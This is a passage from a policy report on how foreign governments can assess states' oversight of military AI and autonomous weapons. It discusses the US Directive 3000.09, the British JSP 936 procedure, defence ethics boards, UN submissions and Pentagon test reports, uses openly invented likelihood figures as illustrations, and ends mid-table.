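Web and news searches on 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, found no new text and no reliable report that the Pentagon had issued one. On 24 July, Just Security had described the update as pending. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new military command for drones and robots but does not mention a revised directive. Public evidence therefore does not show whether the Pentagon has revised the directive or, if it has, what changed.

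The update may be late. But NSPM-11 does not require the Pentagon to publish it, and it also orders a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", so some of the rules could become secret while the 2023 text stays online. A foreign government should treat that text as the latest public standard, which may not be the rule in force. If the United States cited the directive in a certificate, it would need to give the version's date and state that no secret document overrides it. The annual reviews could help if the Pentagon announced the result of each one, even when the directive did not change.

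### What a foreign government can conclude

Because both versions of the directive are public, a foreign government can compare them line by line, as Scharre did. He found that testing no longer had to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, only to "provide sufficient confidence", which he considers a softer requirement. But the new version also limits the area in which a weapon may operate, in addition to the existing limits on time. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

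Readers who notice a change in a published directive may still not know the reason for it. Human Rights Watch saw that the revision had replaced "shall" with "will" throughout, which looked like a weaker obligation. An official explained that the Pentagon's style guide required the new word. The revision also deleted several references to "control", a word the United States had resisted in international talks. The official said this was for technical accuracy and that the requirement for human judgement remained. Campaigners were able to ask him about these changes at a briefing. China would need some equivalent channel, or its analysts might mistake a style edit for a change of policy.

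A foreign government cannot tell from the directive's text whether officials apply it. For example, the 2012 rules on senior review were public for more than six years in which, by the Pentagon's account, no weapon had to undergo such a review. This is why published rules had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 in the earlier illustrations.

Published rules create duties that other people can test. The text alone is worthless, since a state with sham oversight can quickly copy it. Under the 2023 directive, the Pentagon's acquisition guidance must require officials to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, before development and again before fielding. Scharre describes this as adding a box to tick in the acquisition process. An auditor can ask for the document, and its absence is a breach however well the weapon works.

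American auditors compare practice with published standards. In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects, including weapons, did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The finding did not concern senior reviews, but it shows how a published standard can be used to demonstrate publicly that a ministry has fallen short. Legislators also use the directive's text, and NOTUS reported in June that a Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law.

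The reply works only where auditors and legislators can obtain files and publish unwelcome findings. If a government with no independent auditor issued an identical directive, its officials would have the same duties on paper, but nobody could embarrass them for neglecting those duties. A foreign government should therefore give the same text more weight when it comes from a state whose auditors have contradicted the ministry before.

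### What publication gives away

The directive reveals little about capabilities, since it contains no ranges, error rates or names of planned weapons. Most of what it does reveal is in the exemptions. The 2012 version exempted supervised defensive weapons only if they were in the same place as the people they protected. The 2023 version dropped this condition for networked defence. Breaking Defense connected the change with the Pentagon's push to spread its defences over a wide area and network them. An enemy planner could infer that attacking the network might separate some weapons from their supervisors, although the directive does not identify those weapons or specify what they would do once separated.

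The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles suggests that the Pentagon is interested in robots that protect themselves. Scharre points out that it could now put a supervised system such as the Navy's Aegis air defences on an uncrewed vessel without special approval. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that much depends on the word "defending", since almost any attack by a drone in enemy territory could count as self-defence. He gave the example of a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon to protect itself.

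These are weak inferences. An exemption shows that officials wanted to allow a kind of weapon, not that anyone has built it, and drafters often provide for cases that never arise. The testing rules reveal even less. An enemy learns that American weapons should stop or consult an operator when they cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. That might encourage him to stall or run, but he does not know how long he would have to stall or how far he would have to run.

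A government could remove most of this risk by moving its exemptions to a classified annex. But then a foreign reader could no longer tell how much the rules leave out, and would have even less reason to believe a claim that everything is reviewed.

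## Principles, toolkits and review boards in different defence ministries

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but defence ministries also publish material on military AI of every kind, from targeting software to personnel systems. Some of this material states principles, and some sets out procedures for the teams that build or buy a system. A few ministries have boards that advise on policy or review cases, and some of those boards publish their views. A government with sham oversight could quickly copy another country's principles, but it would have trouble faking a board that regularly objects to the ministry's plans.

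### Principles

In February 2020, the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable (Lopez, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, 2020). "Equitable" means that officials try to minimise unintended bias, and "governable" means that people can switch off a system that misbehaves. NATO agreed on six principles in October 2021, which are lawfulness, responsibility, traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. The principles in the British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

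China and Russia also have texts at this level. A 2021 Chinese position paper calls for weapons to stay under human control. Russia's defence ministry has a general concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia submitted to United Nations talks in 2023. Neither text sets out a procedure for project teams or creates a board to review cases.

These lists would allow very different versions of the imaginary loitering munition. They all require someone to answer for it, but they don't specify how often it may mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) explains part of the problem by distinguishing *internal transparency*, meaning that a military's own operators understand a system, from *external transparency* to other states. Militaries usually promise the first and are much less willing to offer the second. A ministry could therefore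 fully keep its promise of "traceability" without showing a foreign government anything.

If 95 per cent of states with real oversight publish principles, and 90 per cent of those with sham oversight do, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06. An observer who was 50 per cent confident that a state's oversight was real would become about 51 per cent confident on learning that it had published principles. These figures are invented, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would raise confidence much more.

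### What survived the Pentagon's change of policy

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that does not mention the five principles. Under the strategy, officials are to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also requires the department to use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. That requirement led to a confrontation with the AI company Anthropic. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon took coercive action after Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

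The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. The principles and most of the guidance built on them are not in a statute, so the board could waive them.

Hegseth went further in a speech, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. "Equitable" is one of the five principles. He redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. This definition leaves out traceability and the ability to switch a system off.

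But neither the strategy nor the speech formally rescinded the principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out the same gap on human control and warned that commanders might interpret the old preference differently or ignore it.

Much of the older material stayed online. A Department of the Air Force page still listed the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI strategy in March 2026. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) publishes the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of questions and tools that a team uses to assess its own project. The CDAO describes the toolkit as voluntary and says it released it publicly to bring transparency to the department's approach. A CDAO page for the toolkit still cited the "DoW AI Ethical Principles" in August 2026, but some of the wording had changed. In February, the CDAO offered help with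 "potential risks and ethical considerations", while the August page mentions only risks. The CDAO was already calling it the "Reliable" AI toolkit on a page from May 2025, so the wording began to change before January 2026.

The offices are harder to trace. The CDAO still exists, and the January strategy gives it many tasks. It used to report directly to the deputy secretary, which the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes as a sign of its importance. In August 2025, the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering office. Slides by Johnson (2025) from that September name him as chief of responsible AI, but it is unclear whether the post outlasted the January strategy.

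In the 2026 defence act, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). The team's framework must include testing procedures and "principles for the ethical use of AI". The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive this requirement because it is in a statute, but the Pentagon could satisfy it with principles quite different from those of 2020.

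### What a withdrawal tells a receiving state

The administration has also withdrawn some rules openly. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". That guidance had barred some uses of AI and required agencies to keep inventories of the riskiest ones. NSPM-11 ordered a replacement policy with reporting requirements within 90 days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed.

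When a state withdraws an oversight policy, that is weak evidence that the policy had some force, and a foreign government would usually be mistaken to take it as proof that the oversight was a sham. A state with sham oversight has little reason to withdraw a text that is no trouble to keep, so a rule that officials bother to remove was probably constraining someone. The evidence is weak because new governments also repeal their predecessors' policies for show.

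The withdrawal shows that a rule that depends on a president's or secretary's signature may not last beyond an election. If a certificate relied on such a rule, the receiving state would need to know how soon it would be told of a change.

Silence about whether the five principles still apply is worse than an open repeal, because the United States could cite them in a certificate and China could not tell whether any project still had to follow them. As with Directive 3000.09, the certificate would need to state which documents are in force.

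### An AI project under the British procedure

Britain's working procedure is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It applies to nearly all military AI, including image recognition, decision support and language models in personnel departments, but not to ordinary search engines or low-risk office tools. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. A British team developing the loitering munition would follow these main steps.

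1. The team takes legal advice at the start. It also identifies its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, who has to ensure that someone is answerable at each stage.
2. It carries out an ethical risk assessment. It must identify everyone the munition could affect, including the people it targets, and assess each mode separately. The mode in which the munition strikes without approval when jammed therefore needs its own analysis.
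3. The team rates the risk by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who must approve the project. The highest ratings go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. A major risk goes to a defence-wide committee, and a moderate or minor one stays with the service or agency concerned.
4. Engineers define the conditions in which the munition is supposed to work, set performance targets and analyse hazards. They must keep separate data for training, testing and verification, the last of these for an independent team.
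5. The verifiers test the munition throughout those conditions and at their limits. They must also show that it behaves safely outside them, for example in deeper snow than its makers planned for.
6. When the munition passes to the army, the army's own senior officer must understand and accept the risk.
7. The army monitors its performance. If the munition starts behaving outside acceptable bounds, the army must take it out of use until officials at the appropriate level have reviewed it. After any retraining, engineers must test old behaviour as well as new.
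8. Each year, the army's executive board sends the ministry a statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by evidence that an auditor could check.

JSP 936 leaves some leeway for a careless or cynical team. The rating in step 3 uses *residual* risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A team too confident in its safeguards could rate the munition "moderate" and keep the decision away from senior officials, although JSP 936 requires special attention for AI that produces physical force. Teams may also tailor requirements they cannot meet, provided they assess the added risk. The cover note describes the whole document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished.

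A foreign reader therefore can't assume that a British project has followed every step. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* adds that the duty to monitor performance has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms.

Still, the procedure creates records, some of which would be safe to release. JSP 936 calls for as much transparency as security permits but doesn't specify which records to publish. For the munition, the records might reasonably be divided as follows.

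| Record | Part the ministry could release | Part it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | That lawyers gave it, and when | The advice itself, which describes targets and modes |
| Ethical risk assessment | The rating, and which office approved it | How the munition behaves when jammed |
| Operating conditions | That engineers defined them before testing | The terrain, weather and camouflage it can handle |
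| Verification | Software version, date, and who tested it | Error rates, and the trouble with tractors in snow |
| Tailoring | How many requirements the team relaxed, and who agreed | Which ones, if they point to untested behaviour |
| Withdrawal from use | Dates of withdrawal and return | The cause |
| Annual statement | Number of projects by rating, and how many officials sent back or halted | Project names |

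Most entries in the middle column show only that the rules are applied. Withdrawal dates and the number of projects halted would also be evidence that the checks find faults, without revealing to an enemy what the faults were. However, if an agency had only one AI weapon, for example, a count of one halted project would reveal that the weapon was out of service.

Britain has released a much less detailed document. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first annual statements from its component organisations, 17 of which had appointed a senior officer. It acknowledges that responsible AI is at "a formative stage" and that a shortage of qualified people is the most significant challenge. A ministry inventing its oversight would probably have given a more favourable account. But the summary does not give the number of projects reviewed, sent back or stopped.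 It ends by urging the ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", which the published text does not list, though the internal version may.

JSP 936 has so far remained in place through a change of government priorities. Its two-yearly review was due by November 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the ministry's Defence AI Centre published a practitioner's handbook in 2026 to support JSP 936.

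### Boards, and what they can stop

Britain's Ministry of Defence also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. According to its official page, the panel has no decision-making authority. Under its terms of reference (Ministry of Defence, 2020), members joined by invitation and minutes could not be published. Members could speak about military AI in general, but not about what the panel discussed.

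The panel became more open after outside pressure. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) describes how the campaign group used a freedom-of-information request to obtain papers that the ministry had refused to publish. The papers showed that independent members had repeatedly asked for more transparency. A month later, officials told the panel that they wanted to publish minutes proactively, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023). They were doing so routinely by the tenth meeting, recorded in the ministry's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 19 February 2025* (2025).

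The Ministry of Defence's AI ethics panel held its eleventh meeting ten months after its tenth. The *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) list academics, an engineer from the arms company BAE Systems, and Richard Moyes, who runs Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. Members called part of the government's defence review "a missed opportunity" and asked to meet more often. The ministry had not yet confirmed who would chair the panel in future.

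These minutes provide some assurance, because a campaigner who thought the panel was a fraud could resign and tell the newspapers. But officials write the minutes and do not attribute the criticisms to anyone. The panel mostly discusses policy, though it has also heard about practice. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), for example, records a briefing from the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency. The panel does not approve weapons, and its outside members cannot stop a project. The British officials who can stop one do not publish their decisions.

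France's defence ethics committee, created in January 2020, has civilian and military members. It too is advisory, but it publishes opinions. In April 2021, it rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons and accepted partly autonomous ones under conditions. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Responsible AI for defence applications* (2021) criticised France for this distinction, because a "partially autonomous" weapon may still select and engage targets itself. The opinion is also weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the defence minister had already ruled out fully autonomous weapons two years earlier.

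NATO's Data and AI Review Board, created in 2022, brings together representatives of the member states. According to JSP 936, the board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI in 2024. Such a standard could eventually let allies compare their procedures, but it would not give the board authority over member states' weapons.

Australian defence researchers published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, which includes a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a contractor's legal and ethical plan. It is closer to the American toolkit than to JSP 936 because it offers teams a method but does not set levels of approval.

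| | Principles | Working procedure | Board or reviewers | Can they stop a project? | What they publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Five, 2020; still cited in August 2026 | Voluntary toolkit; still online in August 2026 | Senior officials, for certain autonomous weapons | Yes, unless a waiver applies | Nothing on individual weapons |
| United Kingdom | Five, 2022; update under discussion in December 2025 | JSP 936, 2024; compulsory, with tailoring | Ethics panel, 2021: officials, academics, industry, a campaigner | No | Minutes, but no case counts |
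| NATO | Six, 2021 | Certification standard in development in 2024 | Review board, 2022: national representatives | No | Not established |
| France | Set out in the ministry's 2019 AI strategy | Not established | Ethics committee, 2020: civilians and military | No | Opinions on types of weapon |
| Australia | Themes in the 2021 method | Checklist, risk matrix and plan, 2021 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
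| China | Position paper, 2021 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Russia | Concept for the armed forces | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Except in the American and British rows, the dates show only when a document or board appeared, and it may no longer be active. Where the table has "not established", a ministry may still have something, perhaps published only in its own language or kept secret.

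None of these bodies regularly publishes adverse opinions on individual projects, which would be the hardest evidence to fake. A state with sham oversight would have to recruit credible outsiders, show them convincing files, and let them criticise the ministry publicly often enough to look independent. It would also have to change some projects in response, or the outsiders would notice that their advice was being ignored. If 20 per cent of states with real oversight had a board that published such opinions, and only 2 per cent of those with sham oversight did, the likelihood ratio would be 10. Minutes like Britain's might have a ratio of 2, which would raise confidence that oversight is real from 50 per cent to 67.

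Publishing a review board's objection to a particular weapon would reveal that the weapon exists and probably what is wrong with it. The board could avoid most of this by publishing only the number of objections and how the ministry responded. It might report, for example, that it objected to four projects in a year, and that the ministry changed two, cancelled one and overruled the board on the fourth. A ministry that was faking its oversight could publish the same numbers, but only if every outside member of the board kept quiet.

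## What governments have told the United Nations about their own oversight

Ethics boards write mainly for domestic readers, but governments have also described their approach to military AI to every other government, in replies that the United Nations collected in 2024 and 2025. The UN asked for views on regulation, so a foreign government looking for evidence of oversight has to find it among arguments about treaties.

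### How the UN came to publish the replies

In December 2023, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General, in resolution 78/241, to ask states for their views on lethal autonomous weapons and the human role in the use of force. The UN's disarmament office wrote to governments on 1 February 2024. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), document A/79/88, contains a summary of about a dozen pages, followed by the replies that arrived by 25 May.

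The number of replies depends on what one counts. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, and 33 from other bodies. According to the *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, the 58 include texts from groups of states and international organisations. A/79/88 prints only 46 of them: 43 from single states, two joint texts and one from the European Union. The others probably missed the deadline, since the UN put late replies only on its website. The printed texts carry the names of 60 states, some more than once. Costa Rica and Guatemala, for example, each submitted a text alone and also signed both joint texts.

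A year later, resolution 79/239 asked for views on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), document A/80/78, prints replies from 31 states and the EU. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, suggests that fewer states replied this time because their positions on autonomous weapons are more developed. The United States did not reply, possibly because the deadline was less than three months after Trump took office.

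The two collections split the subject awkwardly, because the imaginary loitering munition belongs in the 2024 collection while headquarters software that picks its targets belongs in the 2025 one. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that American forces used such software, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran in early 2026. The American reply of 2024 lists general AI policies that might apply to Maven, but the United States sent nothing to the 2025 collection, which covers such software.

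In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted new resolutions on both subjects. Bruun and colleagues do not describe either as asking for new written views. In the resolution on military AI, the Assembly set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. It also told the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) to produce "a written factual summary", according to UNODA. The United States did not attend the meeting. Klare reports that participants considered information exchanges, among other measures, but reached no consensus.

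### What a sample of replies discloses

Most analysis of the replies has focused on who wants a treaty. For example, the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* cites a count by Stop Killer Robots in which 47 of the 58 submissions supported some kind of prohibition or regulation. A receiving state would want to sort the replies by what they disclose about oversight. The table does this for five printed replies, chosen to include three military powers and some other states. The sample is not random, so its proportions are weak evidence about the rest.

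| Reply | Position on regulation | Domestic rules named | Legal reviews of weapons | Testing | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Existing law already applies | Directive 3000.09, AI principles, toolkit, two strategies | Not mentioned | General: "practical steps" against unintended engagements | None |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Existing law has no gap | AI principles | Cites the legal duty | General: acceptance and field tests | None |
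| China, 2024 | Ban "unacceptable" weapons, manage the others | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Joint text of 14 states, 2024 | New treaty | None | Proposed as a treaty article | Proposed as a treaty duty | None |
| Argentina, 2025 | No premature rules | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |

All five state a position, but none describes a weapon that reviewers approved, changed or rejected. The United States has published its policies and wrote that it did so partly to "encourage transparency internationally". It also named two weapons that can select and engage targets, the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems, but only to show that such weapons have long been lawful.

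China divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones without placing any of its own in either group. It also quoted Xi's 2023 call to keep AI "always under human control", a phrase nearly identical to one in the Chinese readouts of 2026. China does not explain in these texts which office enforces it. Argentina called for "verifiable safeguards" but named none of its own.

Russia, which is outside the sample, replied to both calls. Klare described its representative at the June 2026 exchanges as "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". A state can oppose a binding treaty whether its own testers are strict or careless.

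Britain made the most definite claim about its arsenal, that it "does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems". But it defines these as weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility. If British officials decided that a commander's order to launch the imaginary munition was appropriate involvement, Britain could possess the munition and the claim would still be true.

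Some of the printed replies are incomplete. The United States thanked Guterres for posting its "full-length submission online", and the United Kingdom's *Input to UN Secretary-General’s Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* has a longer opening on the UN website than in print. The longer versions may contain more about testing, but they are unlikely to contain secrets. The British copy is marked "OFFICIAL", the lowest British security classification, and the Israeli copy is marked with the Hebrew abbreviation for "unclassified".

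### Legal reviews of new weapons

Many states have a legal duty to review new weapons, and these reviews could produce better evidence. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews.

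Lawyers reviewing the munition would ask whether any treaty bans such a weapon outright, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit the harm to civilians. They would need the trial results to answer. If the results showed that the software mistakes tractors for armoured vehicles in snow, the lawyers might approve the munition only for areas without farms, or only for summer. If engineers then retrained the software, the lawyers might have to repeat the review. Some states told the UN that these reviews are difficult because autonomous weapons may be unpredictable. Another view was that reviews are not enough without specific new rules.

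Few states publish their review procedures, and fewer still publish results. According to the United Nations summary of 2024, this is because no provision governs how to conduct a review or requires a state to publicise the outcome. China's reply calls the protocol "fully applicable" to autonomous weapons but does not mention whether China reviews its own. Canada, also outside the sample, wrote that it conducts "national legal reviews of all new weapons". Because this claim allows no exemptions, it is the hardest kind to support, and a foreign reader cannot tell from it who conducts the reviews or whether any weapon has failed one.

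States have good reason to keep their legal reviews of weapons secret, but the review procedure is much less sensitive. Canada supports voluntary exchanges of information about legal reviews, and Australia hosted expert meetings on reviews of autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. Lawyers at such a meeting could compare what triggers a new review without discussing any particular weapon.

### What the replies are worth as evidence

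The UN publishes and summarises governments' replies without checking them. A state with sham oversight could therefore send a convincing description of its testing without anyone at the UN asking for a document. The summaries usually attribute views to "several States" without naming them. The 2025 summary covers domestic efforts in one sentence, which mentions laws, regulations, strategies and bodies. A reply that only cites public rules provides almost no information beyond the rules themselves.

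States also have no template for their responses. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, wrote a briefing note to support states after the 2025 request, but neither resolution included questions about national oversight. Argentina did not mention legal reviews, but nobody had asked about them, so a reader can't infer that it doesn't conduct them.

The replies create a dated public record that other governments can compare with later conduct. In May 2024, the United States told the UN that it "robustly engages" in international discussions of autonomous weapons, and listed the Pentagon's AI principles as evidence of its commitment to responsible use. It did not reply to the 2025 call, and in December 2025 it voted against the resolutions on both subjects, although it had supported the previous year's resolution on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration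 is among the likely reasons. The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 omitted the principles, and in June the United States missed the Geneva exchanges. It still supports some UN work on the subject, having helped to fund a new UNIDIR centre on AI that year.

This record shows that a statement to the UN can outlast the policy it describes, and that nobody has to correct it. It doesn't show whether American testers became less careful. Twenty-four states have replies of their own in both collections, so many such comparisons are possible.

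A specific factual claim is more useful for this purpose than a principle. If investigators found the wreckage of a British weapon that had chosen its own target, other governments could quote Britain's 2024 denial, and the argument would depend on Britain's definition. British officials knew this when they approved the text, so they had some reason to make sure it was accurate.

### What a standard form would ask

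A form would have to deal with definitions before any questions about numbers. At the Geneva treaty talks, according to Bruun and colleagues, India, Japan and Singapore wanted "autonomous weapon" to mean one that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself. Most other states, including Britain, thought that selection already covers identification. If the form only had a question about how many autonomous weapons a state had reviewed, two states with identical arsenals could give different answers. It should therefore have a separate question for each function.

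Disclosure should also cover what the human does. In its 2024 reply, Palestine warned that "the mindless click of a keyboard button" could take a weapon outside the definition of autonomy. Several states agreed that nominal human input is not enough.

The questions below draw on the replies and on the gaps in them.

| Question | Why ask it | Secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions bring a system under your rules, and does headquarters software count? | States disagree about definitions | Very low, since the answer describes rules |
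| What must a person know and do before a system uses force? | Palestine's objection to token input | Low for a general rule. High for one weapon, because an enemy could learn when jamming would cut out the operator |
| Who conducts legal reviews, and which software changes require a new one? | No treaty sets a procedure | Low |
| How many reviews ended in approval, restriction or refusal? | States rarely publish results | Moderate, because a small count can reveal a new programme |
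| Who tests systems, at which stages, and do the testers answer to the developers? | Several states stressed testing throughout a system's life | Low without trial conditions and scores, high with them |
| How many incidents did you investigate? | Several states wanted reports of incidents that might have broken the law | High, because an enemy could match incidents to its own battle records |
| How many systems skipped a required step, and do any secret rules override the public ones? | Published rules can allow waivers | Moderate, because a waiver suggests an urgent programme |

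The form could limit how much states reveal when they answer its questions about legal reviews. A large military could report that its lawyers restricted or refused between five and ten weapons over three years. This would show that the reviews had consequences without identifying the weapons. A small state that reviews one weapon a year could not hide it in such a range, and might reasonably answer only the question about procedure.

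A form that asked for the number of refusals would also make an omission more informative. Almost no state reports refusals now, so leaving them out means nothing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 per cent of states with real oversight would answer and only 20 per cent of those with sham oversight would. States with sham oversight would then be twice as likely to leave the line blank, and a blank would lower the receiving state's confidence that the oversight is real from 50 per cent to 33. The effect would be weaker if honest states left the line blank for security reasons. The form could reduce that problem by letting a state tick "withheld" and give a reason, although a state with sham oversight could do the same.

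The Geneva talks work by consensus, so agreeing on a form there would be difficult. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the talks ended in November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could ask the Secretary-General to attach a form to the next call for views even if Russia and the United States objected, though it could not make either country fill it in.

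UNIDIR's new centre might be a better place to draft the form's questions. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have all given it money, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), so none of them could easily dismiss the form as a rival's project. The institute's head was vague about what the centre's new forum on military AI would do, and the plans he described did not include a reporting form. Even a good form might attract replies as scant as those states submit each year under the Biological Weapons Convention.

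## Public summaries of military test results

None of the UN replies in the sample described the trials of a particular weapon. The Pentagon has published such descriptions for at least 25 years in the annual reports of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Congress created the director's office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in combat and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* by the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), an American watchdog group.

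### What the testing office does and prints

The armed services run the trials, while the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the plans, sends observers and evaluates the results. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as field tests "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether typical military users could operate the weapon in combat. By law, the director is independent of the officials who buy weapons and has access to any Pentagon record they consider necessary for the job. In a report to Congress due by 31 January each year, the director must assess any waivers of test requirements and departures from test plans.

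DOT&E's latest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March and covers the year to September 2025. The office was then overseeing 173 systems. An entry usually describes the system and its mission, then assesses whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective (a unit can carry out its mission with it), suitable (it is reliable and troops can maintain it) and survivable (it can withstand attack, including cyberattack). The details are often in a classified report. For example, the public entry on an Army air-defence launcher says that soldiers defeated "a subset of threats" but not which ones.

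DOT&E found the testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. It had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four of them (36 per cent) fully effective, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a drop that large would happen by chance about one time in five, so it doesn't show that American weapons are getting worse. But a ministry with sham oversight would be unlikely to announce that seven of 11 systems were less than fully effective, and the total alone doesn't reveal any particular weapon's weakness.

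### How much left the public edition

In January 2022, DOT&E split its report into a public edition and a restricted one for the Pentagon and Congress. The restricted edition contained "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret, but officials may not release it freely. The acting director, Raymond O'Toole, said some of it "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands". Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs’ performance, flaws* (2022) counted 22 programmes with information missing from the public edition.

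The public edition kept only a description of the Marines' CH-53K helicopter and a list of its test events, although earlier reports had examined its gearbox and rotor problems in detail. The cuts for drones were smaller and included details of delays to the Fire Scout's shipboard tests and some recommendations about an uncrewed minesweeping boat. The armed services decided what to restrict, so the organisations being examined could limit which of the examiner's findings the public saw.

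It is unclear how much this protected. POGO obtained and published the restricted edition, which gave the average availability of the F-35 fighter fleet as 61 per cent, according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense (2022) found little in the F-35 section that would surprise people who followed the programme closely. Other sections may have been more sensitive, such as the one on how well a new aircraft carrier's combat system could defeat incoming threats.

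Congress amended the law in December 2022 to require a version with no restrictions on circulation. The following month, DOT&E returned to a single public edition, described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges* (2023). DOT&E had left the performance of the Army's augmented-reality goggles out of the 2022 public edition, but in the 2023 edition it reported soldiers' complaints that they couldn't tell friend from foe while wearing them. Publishing those complaints is good evidence of honest testing, but it also shows an enemy how the goggles might fail.

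On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quotes the Pentagon's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". But in mid-August POGO found that the files were still available at their old addresses, and it posted links to them on its own site. Foreign intelligence services have also had years to save copies. Removing the links therefore mainly inconveniences ordinary readers, although withholding future reports would protect new information.

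POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws, one requiring an unrestricted version of the report and the other requiring the Pentagon to post such reports online. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future reports would be public. Staff cuts have reduced the capacity of the office that produces the reports to oversee testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The next report is due by 31 January 2027. If it is available only behind a login, the United States will have withdrawn some of the best evidence it could attach to a certificate.

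### Three entries from the latest report

Three entries in the 2026 report are about systems that operate with some independence. Air Launched Effects are small Army drones that launch from other aircraft and can work alone or as a swarm. After launch, the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship. The MQ-25 is an uncrewed tanker that will refuel Navy aircraft from a carrier. The entries don't cover how much AI each system uses.

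| System | What the entry reports | What a foreign reader learns about oversight | What the reader learns about capability |
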